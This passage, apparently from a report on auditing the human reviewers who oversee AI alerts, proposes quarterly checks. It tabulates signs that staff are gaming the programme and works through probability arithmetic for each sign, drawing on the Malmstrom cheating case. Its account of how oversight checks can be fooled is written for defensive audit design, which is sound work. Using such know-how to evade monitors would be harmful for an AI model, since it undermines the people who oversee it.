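The auditors don't need anyone's medical details or individual practice results. The company can also keep the most dangerous test results on its own premises and let the auditors read them there.

An annual audit alone is too slow for this work. Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Desai describes a new service that combines a standard audit of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter. For a review desk, a quarterly check of planted cases and closed alerts would be a reasonable minimum, with a fuller audit once a year.

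### Signs that someone is gaming the programme

An auditor can find some problems in the programme's own data. Each of these signs also has an innocent explanation:

| Sign | What may be wrong | Innocent explanation | How to tell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearly everyone gets a perfect score | Someone has leaked the answers | The test is easy, or covers a short published list | Give a new test of equal difficulty without notice |
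| Nobody reports their own errors | People expect to suffer for it | The desk is small, or people don't notice their errors | Re-review closed alerts, then ask privately |
| Nobody is ever suspended | People hide illness, or managers can't spare them | Unfit staff take ordinary sick leave or swap shifts | Compare with sick leave and shift changes |
| Many written reviews use identical wording | Reviewers are copying each other or an AI model | The lab provides a template, or the alerts are nearly identical | Check whether the text fits the details of each alert |
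| Surprise checks go much worse than announced ones | People prepare for tests but are careless otherwise | The surprise cases were harder, or the sample was small | Use equally hard cases and more of them |

Simple arithmetic can show when an innocent explanation for perfect scores becomes unlikely. Suppose 40 reviewers take a rules test of 40 questions, and each knows 97 per cent of the material. About 12 of them should get a perfect score. For 35 to do so, the reviewers would have to miss only about one question in 300. Either the test is much easier than the lab thought, or some of them had help. On a test of a short list of emergency actions that everyone has learned by heart, 40 perfect scores would be normal.

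A month without error reports is stronger evidence of a problem on a busy desk than on a small one. If re-review suggests that a desk wrongly closes 100 alerts a month, and reviewers later notice one in ten of these mistakes, they should have about ten errors to report. A month with no reports is then very unlikely to be due to chance. On a small desk where reviewers notice an average of one error a month, they would have nothing to report in more than a third of months.

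Suspensions are rarer, so an auditor needs several years of data. If each of 40 overseers has a 5 per cent chance of needing to stand down in a given year, the desk has a 13 per cent chance of a year without any suspensions. The chance of three such years in a row is about 0.2 per cent.

Surprise checks can also mislead when they include few cases. Suppose reviewers catch 19 of 20 problems in an announced test and 14 of 20 in a surprise one. Even if the two tests were equally hard, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 9 per cent of the time. With 200 problems in each test, chance would be very unlikely to produce the same percentage gap.

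The share of perfect scores would have been a better sign of the cheating at Malmstrom than the pass rate. People who averaged 95 per cent should have got a perfect score on only about one test in five. Comparing pass rates would not have exposed the cheating, because nearly all missileers also passed the surprise test in January 2014.

The rule against setting targets for error reports should cover all these signs. Otherwise managers will produce numbers that meet the targets, and the auditor will lose useful clues. She should not treat a sign as proof of misconduct, but should first talk privately with several overseers, who will usually know whether a template or a leaked test explains the pattern. If she still suspects a leak, she should give everyone a new test within days, before its questions can spread.
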